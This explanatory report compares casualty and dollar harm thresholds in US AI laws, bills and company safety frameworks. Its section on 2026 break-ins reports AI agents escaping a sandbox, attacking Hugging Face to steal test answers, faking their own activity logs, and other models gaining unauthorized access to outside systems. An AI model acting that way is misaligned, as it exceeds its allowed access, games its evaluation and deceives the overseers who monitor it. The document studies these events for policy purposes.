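# Monetary and casualty thresholds in AI regulation, and how unlike harms are compared

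## What a harm threshold is and what it decides

A harm threshold is the amount of harm at which a legal or company rule takes effect. Legislators usually define it in casualties, money, or both, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In AI law, these thresholds appear mostly in statutes and bills about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some AI companies use similar figures in their own safety policies. Computer-crime law and industrial safety rules used harm thresholds long before AI laws did.

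In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value on some measure gets more regulatory scrutiny. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047. Its discussion of thresholds mainly concerns rules for deciding which companies to regulate. Much of it also applies to harm thresholds, though some of it fits them poorly.

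### Three thresholds in one law

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, contains three kinds of threshold that are easy to confuse. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A **coverage threshold** determines who is regulated. Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Neither figure measures harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, note that recent models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fall below the computing threshold, even though US government testers found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

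The harm threshold is part of the definition of "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

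A **capability threshold** is a level of model ability that a developer treats as a sign that serious harm has become possible. SB 53 sets no number for it and instead requires each large developer to choose its own threshold and describe it in a published safety framework.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model above the law's computing threshold. The company meets the coverage threshold, so the law applies to it. It must then write down which abilities, such as helping a novice culture a dangerous pathogen, would make it suspect that a model could cause a catastrophe. The harm threshold defines "catastrophe" for this purpose. The company tests the model for those abilities rather than counting casualties, because no harm has occurred yet.

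### What crossing the line switches on

A number of casualties has no legal effect until somebody attaches a consequence to it. In the AI texts so far there are five.

The mildest consequence of a harm threshold is a duty to assess risk. Under SB 53, a large developer must examine whether its models pose a catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, and publish summaries of the results. It can meet these requirements and still release the model.

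SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters of the trained system) or loss of control over the model is reportable if even one person is hurt as a result. The 50-person and $1 billion figures matter only for the other two kinds of reportable incident: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model's deception of its own developer in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased.

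A harm threshold can also determine which harms a developer can be held liable for in court. SB 53 mostly avoids this. Its fines, up to $1 million per violation, are for failures such as not reporting or making false statements, not for the deaths or losses themselves. SB 1047 went further by creating new liability for AI-caused harms, which Singer and Phillips-Robins list among critics' objections to the bill.

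The fourth consequence is immunity from liability. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights, through weapons of mass destruction or through autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The figures are similar to California's, but the Illinois bill uses them to define when a developer can be immune. A developer is not liable for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill, and critics called it unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill has not become law. The Senate sent it back to the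 Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, according to the docket in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

On a plain reading, the shield has the strange result that injuring more people can free a developer from liability. Suppose an autonomous model injures people through what would be criminal negligence in a human. If it injures 99, they can sue under ordinary law, but if it injures 100, a developer that was careless but not reckless, and that had its documents in order, owes them nothing.

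The fifth consequence is a government power to stop a model. The main example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that adopts California's 50-person and $1 billion figures almost word for word. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

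The same bill would also require the largest developers to hire government-licensed verifiers to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. If a catastrophic risk materialized in a model that a licensed verifier had assessed, nobody could sue the verifier for the losses. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk therefore triggers both the government's power to intervene and the verifier's immunity.

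Whether a given number is strict or lax depends on the kind of rule it appears in. A higher threshold favors the developer in a rule that imposes duties, because fewer duties apply, but favors victims in an immunity rule, because it shrinks the immunity. Lowering the threshold would therefore increase protection in California and reduce it in Illinois.

### Before the event and after it

The two bills that would let the government stop a model differ in when somebody has to apply the test. Under the FRONTIER Act, somebody must judge in advance whether a model could cause more than 50 casualties and whether that prospect is close. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, mostly covers events that have already happened. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, which includes loss-of-control events and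 unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. These numbers are far lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but where the power depends on the casualty figure, the department could act only after at least ten people had died.

A test applied before any harm occurs is a forecast, and the forecaster may be mistaken or may have reasons to prefer one answer. A test applied afterwards rests on evidence, but it comes too late to prevent the harm, and officials still have to count the losses and trace them to the model. Bommasani and colleagues discuss a version of this problem, which they call "determination time". A developer can estimate how much computing a model will use before training begins, but can learn what the model is able to do only once it exists, and can observe its effects on the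 world only after release. An obligation is hard to impose if it requires action before the relevant quantity can be known.

SB 53 uses both tests, but they don't quite fit together. "Catastrophic risk" is defined by harm that could happen, while one of the reportable incidents, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", requires harm that has happened. If a model gives expert help with a biological weapon that could have killed thousands, but the attack is bungled and kills 12, one could say that a catastrophic risk materialized, since the risk was large enough and it came about. One could also say that it didn't, since the harm stayed under 50. Singer and Phillips-Robins summarize the trigger as "materialized catastrophic harm", which leans towards the second reading, but the wording of the statute seems to allow either.

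The FRONTIER Act's drafters dropped the injury requirement for reporting stolen weights and loss of control, so those events would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, complains that the government would see a lot but could still act only on large events. That is nearly right, except that the government could use its emergency power at the *prospect* of a large event, which is a lower bar than the event itself, though still a high one.

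### How bad and how likely

Safety engineers usually treat risk as a combination of severity (how bad the harm would be) and probability (how likely it is). In mature industries they put numbers on both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

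SB 53 sets an exact figure for severity but not for probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Suppose one model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that kills 40 people, and another has a one in 100,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 60. Multiplying severity by probability gives an expected toll of four deaths for the first model and 0.0006 for the second. Yet the first model's accident falls outside the definition (assuming few injuries and little property damage), while the second's is large enough to count if a one in 100,000 chance is "material".

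There is a reasonable case for leaving probability out of a legal threshold. Aviation regulators can demand one in a billion because engineers have decades of flight records and can break an aircraft into parts with known failure rates. Nobody has anything similar for AI-assisted bioterrorism, so writing a probability into law might only lead people to invent estimates. The FRONTIER Act does consider likelihood, but without setting a number. Its standard for adequate safeguards is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the "probability and magnitude" of both, and it gives no figures for that comparison.

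In practice, companies use capability thresholds instead, which makes Ziosi and colleagues uneasy because capability is a proxy for risk. It mainly captures whether a harm is possible, and often leaves out factors outside the model that affect the harm's likelihood, such as how many people are trying to cause it.

### Why legislators write numbers

A legislature can regulate AI harms without setting a numerical threshold. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported that US senators were debating in September 2026 whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that AI developers are taking "reasonable steps" to prevent harm, a standard that lawyers call a duty of care. Such a standard can cover an accident with 20 deaths as easily as one with 200. Its weakness is that companies may not learn what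 "reasonable" means until an official or a court tells them.

Numerical thresholds can make it more certain how a law applies. They also limit the law's scope, which makes it easier to pass and spares small firms. American labor law exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and the Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Bommasani and colleagues use both as precedents. Firms also know a numerical threshold in advance, so they can prepare.

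These are good arguments for coverage thresholds but weaker ones for harm thresholds, at least when the test comes before the event. A company can look up its revenue, but it has to forecast how many people its next model might kill. Bommasani and colleagues recommend checking how early a threshold's quantity can be determined, how easily it can be measured and whether outsiders can verify it, and forecast casualties do poorly on all three. On verification, they cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, which seems to have led to widespread "null compliance". Developers covered by SB 53 also make their own forecasts, though they have to publish summaries of them.

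California's legislators adopted those three checks almost unchanged. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year with early determination, simplicity and outside verification in mind. The review covers only the coverage definitions, so nobody has to revisit the harm figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the computing and spending thresholds by regulation, with inflation among the factors to consider, but not the harm figures. Inflation will therefore slowly lower the real value of the $1 billion threshold without affecting the casualty threshold.

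Any sharp threshold also loses detail because, as Bommasani and colleagues put it, most risks vary continuously and thresholds do not. Under "more than 50", an event with 51 casualties falls into a different legal category from one with 50. Even the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act misstates this cutoff as "50+ deaths or serious injuries", which includes an event with exactly 50 casualties, though the bill excludes it.

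A high threshold also means that governments receive less information. Singer and Phillips-Robins think that SB 53's demanding test for incident reports will spare companies some work and may leave governments less able to deal with later harms. The California report counters that reporting systems in other fields have sometimes been overwhelmed by trivial reports, so it is better to start with a narrow set of harms and widen it as evidence comes in. Both points seem right, and they suggest that the threshold for reporting an event should be well below the threshold for stopping a model. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this than SB 53 does.

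### What a number leaves open

After agreeing on a figure, legislators still have to decide which losses count. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe SB 53's monetary threshold as $1 billion in "economic damages", which would ordinarily include lost output and wages, but the statute refers to damage to, or loss of, tangible or intangible property. The FRONTIER Act uses the same wording but excludes a fall in the value of equity, so a stock-market crash would not count by itself.

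Thresholds also differ in whether they add up harm from separate incidents over time. California and the House bill count only the harm from a single incident, so six incidents with ten casualties each do not count as 60. The Illinois definition does not state this limit, so it might allow incidents to be added together, which, oddly, would mean reaching immunity sooner.

Applying a harm threshold also requires deciding who caused the harm. For example, a person may plan an attack with a model's help, and other software may carry it out. SB 53 counts the resulting harm if the model "materially" contributed to it, and the Illinois text counts it if the model caused or "materially enabled" it. Neither text defines how large a share of the cause counts as material.

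A harm threshold also depends on what the harm is compared with. SB 53 excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models), so in effect it compares the harm with a world without such models. Developers often prefer to measure "marginal risk", the amount a model adds to some baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found them using several baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. If the baseline keeps changing, each release can pass because it looks only slightly more dangerous than the one before it, while the total risk keeps rising.

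## Casualty and dollar definitions in AI laws and bills

Five American AI laws and bills now use the same two thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. California enacted them first, in SB 53. New York, Illinois and the House sponsors of the FRONTIER Act copied them, and in 2026 the AI company Anthropic put them in its own draft federal bill. The texts differ more than these shared thresholds suggest. A harm must meet other conditions before its size matters, and the consequences range from paperwork to a court order against the model.

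### From "mass casualties" to "more than 50"

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined "critical harm" as "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage, but didn't specify how many casualties counted as "mass". A catch-all covered other grave harms of comparable severity, so a harm could count without reaching the dollar figure. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as the legislature first passed it in 2025, defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, with no catch-all.

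Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She signed the resulting amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the threshold of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion.

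The amendments probably weakened New York's act overall, even though they roughly halved its casualty figure and a lower figure should mean more protection in a law that imposes duties. The first version forbade large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and DWT lists no such ban among the amended duties. The reporting rule also narrowed. Originally, a developer had to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, most kinds of report are due only after somebody has been hurt.

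AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 as an enacted frontier law, along with California's and New York's. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), all three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically.

The table compares the main laws and bills. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. An "autonomous crime" is conduct by a model, with little or no human oversight, that would be a crime if a person did it.

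| Text and status | People | Money | Incident rule | Listed causes | Exclusions and conditions | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million in damage | A series of cyberattacks could count together | CBRN weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; autonomous crime; comparable grave harm | Publicly accessible information; no material contribution by the model | Duty of reasonable care, audits, shutdown capability, incident reports |
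| SB 53, California (in force 2026) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Single incident | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; autonomous cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; escape from control | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; no material contribution | Risk planning, publication, incident reports |
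| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed (2025) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | None stated | CBRN weapon; autonomous crime | Harm by another person, unless the developer was a substantial factor and could have foreseen and prevented it | Ban on deploying models with unreasonable risk; safety protocol; incident reports |
| RAISE Act as amended (in force January 2027) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Single incident | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with a 72-hour reporting deadline |
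| SB 3444, Illinois (in committee) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage to property rights | None stated | CBRN weapon; autonomous crime | No shield for intent or recklessness, or without published safety documents | Immunity from liability |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (in committee) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, ignoring falls in equity value | Single incident | Non-public help with a CBRN or cyber weapon; otherwise as SB 53 | As SB 53 | Planning, outside verification, incident reports, suspension orders |
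| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage | Not reported | Biological weapon; cyberattack; escape from control | Risk must be foreseeable and imminent | Court order blocking a model |

### Conditions besides the number

A very large disaster can fall outside SB 53's catastrophe rules. Suppose a frontier model running a railway's signals makes an error and causes a collision that kills 200 passengers, four times the law's casualty figure. Nobody built a weapon, and the model did not escape anyone's control. Apart from cyberattacks, the only crimes that count for an unsupervised model are murder, assault, extortion and theft. A signalling error is none of these, and neither is a run of bad trades by an AI agent that loses $5 billion of its owner's money. Ordinary negligence law still applies to both cases.

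SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act had a wider criminal test that included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence. The rail crash might have counted under either bill, if a court could determine what gross negligence means for software.

The casualty and dollar thresholds in SB 53 are also separate tests, and the statute has no way of combining them. An attack that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither. The casualty test counts deaths and serious injuries equally, so 51 serious injuries meet it but 50 deaths do not. The statute does not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether a broken arm or a lasting psychiatric illness would count.

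Even if the harm is large enough and has a listed cause, it counts only if the model materially contributed to it. An attack would probably meet the definition if the model had helped a terrorist through months of failed laboratory work, but would be unlikely to if the terrorist had used a chatbot only to translate a bus timetable.

The exclusion for public information is harder to apply, because it depends on whether the information exists elsewhere in "a substantially similar form". If a model recites a recipe from a chemistry textbook, the exclusion plainly applies. If it gathers fragments from forty papers and corrects the user's mistakes along the way, a developer could argue that the exclusion still applies because every fragment was already public, while a critic could object that the tutoring was not. Most of the help that worries biosecurity researchers is of this second kind, so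 how much of it the exclusion covers depends largely on how officials interpret "form".

The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it can include risks from in-house experiments on a model that the public cannot access.

Even for a risk that meets all these conditions, the state laws require only planning, publication and incident reports. New York's fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations. California's are capped at $1 million, although an earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

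### How the House bill edits California's definition

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan kept California's figures in the FRONTIER Act but changed much of the wording around them. The House text of their bill adds cyber weapons to the weapons that a model might help somebody make. California's definition counts a cyberattack if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal gang that used a model to write malware but directed every step itself could do $2 billion of damage without meeting the definition. Under the House bill, the model's help with the malware would be enough if that help was not publicly available.

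California requires "expert-level" assistance with a weapon. The House drafters replaced that requirement with assistance that is "not publicly available", which may cause trouble. Suppose a free, downloadable model already gives the same help with a pathogen as a new commercial one. California's exclusion for public information disregards what other foundation models provide, so the new model's help still counts. Under the House wording, the developer could argue that the help is publicly available from the free model and so falls outside the weapons clause. That argument would exempt more assistance as free models improve. The sponsors could prevent this by also disregarding other foundation models in the weapons clause, as they do in the bill's separate exclusion for public information.

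The Secretary of Commerce's emergency powers depend on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this means that the risk must be present or impending, not the attack itself, so the definition covers any model that poses such a risk today, even if the attack would come years from now. A court might well require more urgency. The Secretary could stop a model soon after a worrying test result under the literal reading, but might have to wait for signs of an actual plot under the stricter one.

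If Congress passes the bill, this wording would largely displace the state definitions. In its summary of the bill, Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the state laws that the preemption clause is meant to override. States could no longer impose new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk.

### The dispute over Illinois SB 3444

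Illinois's SB 3444 defines critical harm almost exactly as New York's legislature first did, with the same figures and two causes. New York's bill required developers to take precautions against harm on that scale. The Illinois bill would instead exempt them from liability for it if they had published their safety documents and met the bill's lenient standard of fault.

OpenAI said it backed the bill because it reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). The company also said it hoped state laws would inform a national framework. Immunity could make the technology more available, since a developer that fears ruin over one accident may hold back a useful product. But immunity by itself makes nothing safer, so any reduction in risk depends entirely on the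 safety documents. Munis reports that the bill requires a public safety plan but has no measure for enforcing it.

SB 3444 would protect a developer from liability unless it acted intentionally or recklessly. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that the law typically does not consider state of mind when a highly dangerous activity causes harm. She also expects intent to be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the approach "pretty indefensible", since developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

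The difference between negligence and recklessness matters in practice because the bill would protect a negligent developer but not a reckless one. A developer that skips a standard safety test because it is in a hurry is negligent. One that runs the test, sees the model fail and releases it anyway is probably reckless. The bill therefore gives companies a reason to avoid finding out whether their models are unsafe. Publishing a plan that promises the test would reduce this problem only if someone checked that the company had run it.

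Anthropic came out against the bill in April 2026. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's protection, since victims of smaller accidents could still sue, as could anyone able to prove recklessness. But the shield does cover help with biological and nuclear weapons, where the losses would be greatest. Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, would set up incident reporting, and would make developers liable when their models seriously harm children.

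Experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and a month later the Senate sent it back to committee. Illinois has meanwhile enacted the reporting duties in SB 315.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The list of causes in this summary is narrower than California's and doesn't include chemical or nuclear weapons, though the press accounts may be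 abbreviating the text.

Critics objected to the procedure as much as to the numbers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would also have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

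Suppose Commerce officials learn that a newly released model gives reliable help with a dangerous virus. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without notice if the danger left no time for it. The developer could then demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until the officials persuaded a judge. The developer could lose up to 45 days of business under the House bill's provisional order if the officials are wrong, whereas Anthropic's procedure would leave the danger in place during the court's review if they are right. A risk of more than 50 casualties seems large enough to justify accepting a mistaken order, at least for a few days.

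Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, and that courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace hazards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied that workplace officials can already get a temporary order without notifying the employer. He added that an AI catastrophe, unlike ordinary workplace dangers, might be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue afterwards.

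Cimino defended the numbers by saying that Anthropic had taken them directly from California law. The figures are the same, but their legal effect is different. California's SB 53 uses 50 casualties and $1 billion to define what a developer must plan for, and it gives the state no power to stop a model at any level of risk. The draft would use the same figures to limit the government's power to block models. Leaving a model likely to kill 30 people outside California's planning duty is a modest loss, but leaving it outside the draft's blocking power matters much more. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

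He also wrote that the threshold would not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools, including its national security powers. The point about liability separates the draft from SB 3444 and makes Anthropic's positions in Illinois and Washington easier to reconcile. The point about government tools seems to conflict with Stanciuc's report that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar restriction, since its emergency orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. On Hashim's reading, Anthropic's draft goes further because it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

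Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and with ways to handle containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, called its contents "sensible policies", but by October 20 Anthropic had promised to rewrite the preemption wording.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a competing Senate bill, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether the bill would include a numerical threshold.

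### The 2026 break-ins and the duty to report

Events in the summer of 2026 tested the reporting rules. On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED reported that the intruder took more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. It had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

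The break-in seems to be the kind of event SB 53 was meant to cover. The models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack that no human had ordered, which are two of the three causes of catastrophic risk listed in the law. But reporting to the state depends on a separate list of four kinds of critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena checked the break-in against each.

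Three of the four categories require actual harm. Nobody suffered bodily injury, so the weight-theft and loss-of-control categories could not apply. The financial damage was limited, far below the $1 billion that a materialized catastrophe would seem to require. That left the deception category, which has no casualty figure. It requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

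Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, were unsure whether the first element was met, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the second was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. They expected the third to be the hardest to meet, because almost any gain in ability raises catastrophic risk somewhat, and this incident had injured no one.

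At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, the official responsible at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local (2026). Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the findings of an outside investigation. About 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board, some 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like the first element, deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring, but this evidence became public only after Snow had said that no report was due.

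Arnold and Llerena had warned of this circularity. Officials need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or how dangerous it has become, but under SB 53 a report is due only once someone, in practice the developer, already knows those things.

The lack of a duty to report also limited what others could learn, because OpenAI let outside investigators in voluntarily and set the terms. They could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the failure. A mandatory report would not have filled all these gaps, since the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, but it would have given officials a basis for asking further questions.

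A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 was not to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. That is a fair reading, since the drafters deliberately kept the list of reportable incidents short. According to the analysis for the California State Assembly, they had earlier narrowed some categories to events that result in actual harm. But the agents' escape was not a routine cybersecurity incident, and a brief report about it would have taken OpenAI very little effort. Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the reporting threshold to the burden of the report, so that any surprising or worrying event requires a short notice and the high thresholds apply only to more demanding disclosures.

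Other texts would have treated the break-in differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control is reportable even if nobody is hurt, and agents that escape a sandbox and attack another company seem to qualify. But the bill does not define "loss of control". If a developer mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and a model following its instructions broke into a real company, the developer could argue that it had misconfigured its network but never lost control of the model.

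State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he may be right. The bill's reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls, and neither required injury or deception. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, a condition much like the one Arnold and Llerena found hardest to satisfy in SB 53.

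Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems, and Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that revive parts of SB 1047 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

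It is not publicly known whether any developer reported one of these break-ins to California anyway. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state may also have heard about the break-ins through the summaries that large developers must send it, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A company that has made no such assessment has nothing to summarize. The summaries are confidential, and incident reports are also exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual account of the incidents it has reviewed, but the account will be anonymized and aggregated, so the public may learn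 that someone filed a report without learning who.

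## Harm thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

SB 53 requires each large developer to decide which model abilities could lead to a catastrophe and to publish its answer. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun doing this voluntarily in 2023, in documents usually called safety frameworks. Nobody can observe deaths or financial losses in an unreleased model, so a framework has to translate them into something an engineer can test.

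### From deaths to test scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a far higher threshold than any of the American laws and bills, defining "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The first version, from December 2023, gave the same dollar figure but no number of casualties. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers many smaller harms, and that it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

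OpenAI uses the figure mainly to choose which dangers to track. For each candidate, it builds a threat model, which describes how an AI ability could lead to harm on that scale. It tracks the danger only if a causal path is plausible, tests can measure the ability, and the harm would be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

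Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Nuclear weapons don't, although one could kill far more people than the definition requires. Because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, the company can't fully study the danger and has made them a subject for further research instead. A danger can therefore stay off the tracked list because it is hard to measure, however many people it might kill.

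OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each tracked category. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while one at the "Critical" level could open an unprecedented route. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (those unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

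OpenAI doesn't use the casualty and dollar figures to justify its specific capability thresholds. For the Critical cyber threshold, it describes a lone attacker hacking military or industrial systems and says this could lead to catastrophe, but it doesn't estimate how many people the attack would kill or how much likelier a Critical model would make it. It comes a little closer in the biological category, where it warns that a new pathogen could cause millions of deaths. Still, an outsider can't derive either capability threshold from the figure of "thousands of people". Experts inside and outside the company judged that the capabilities matched that level of harm.

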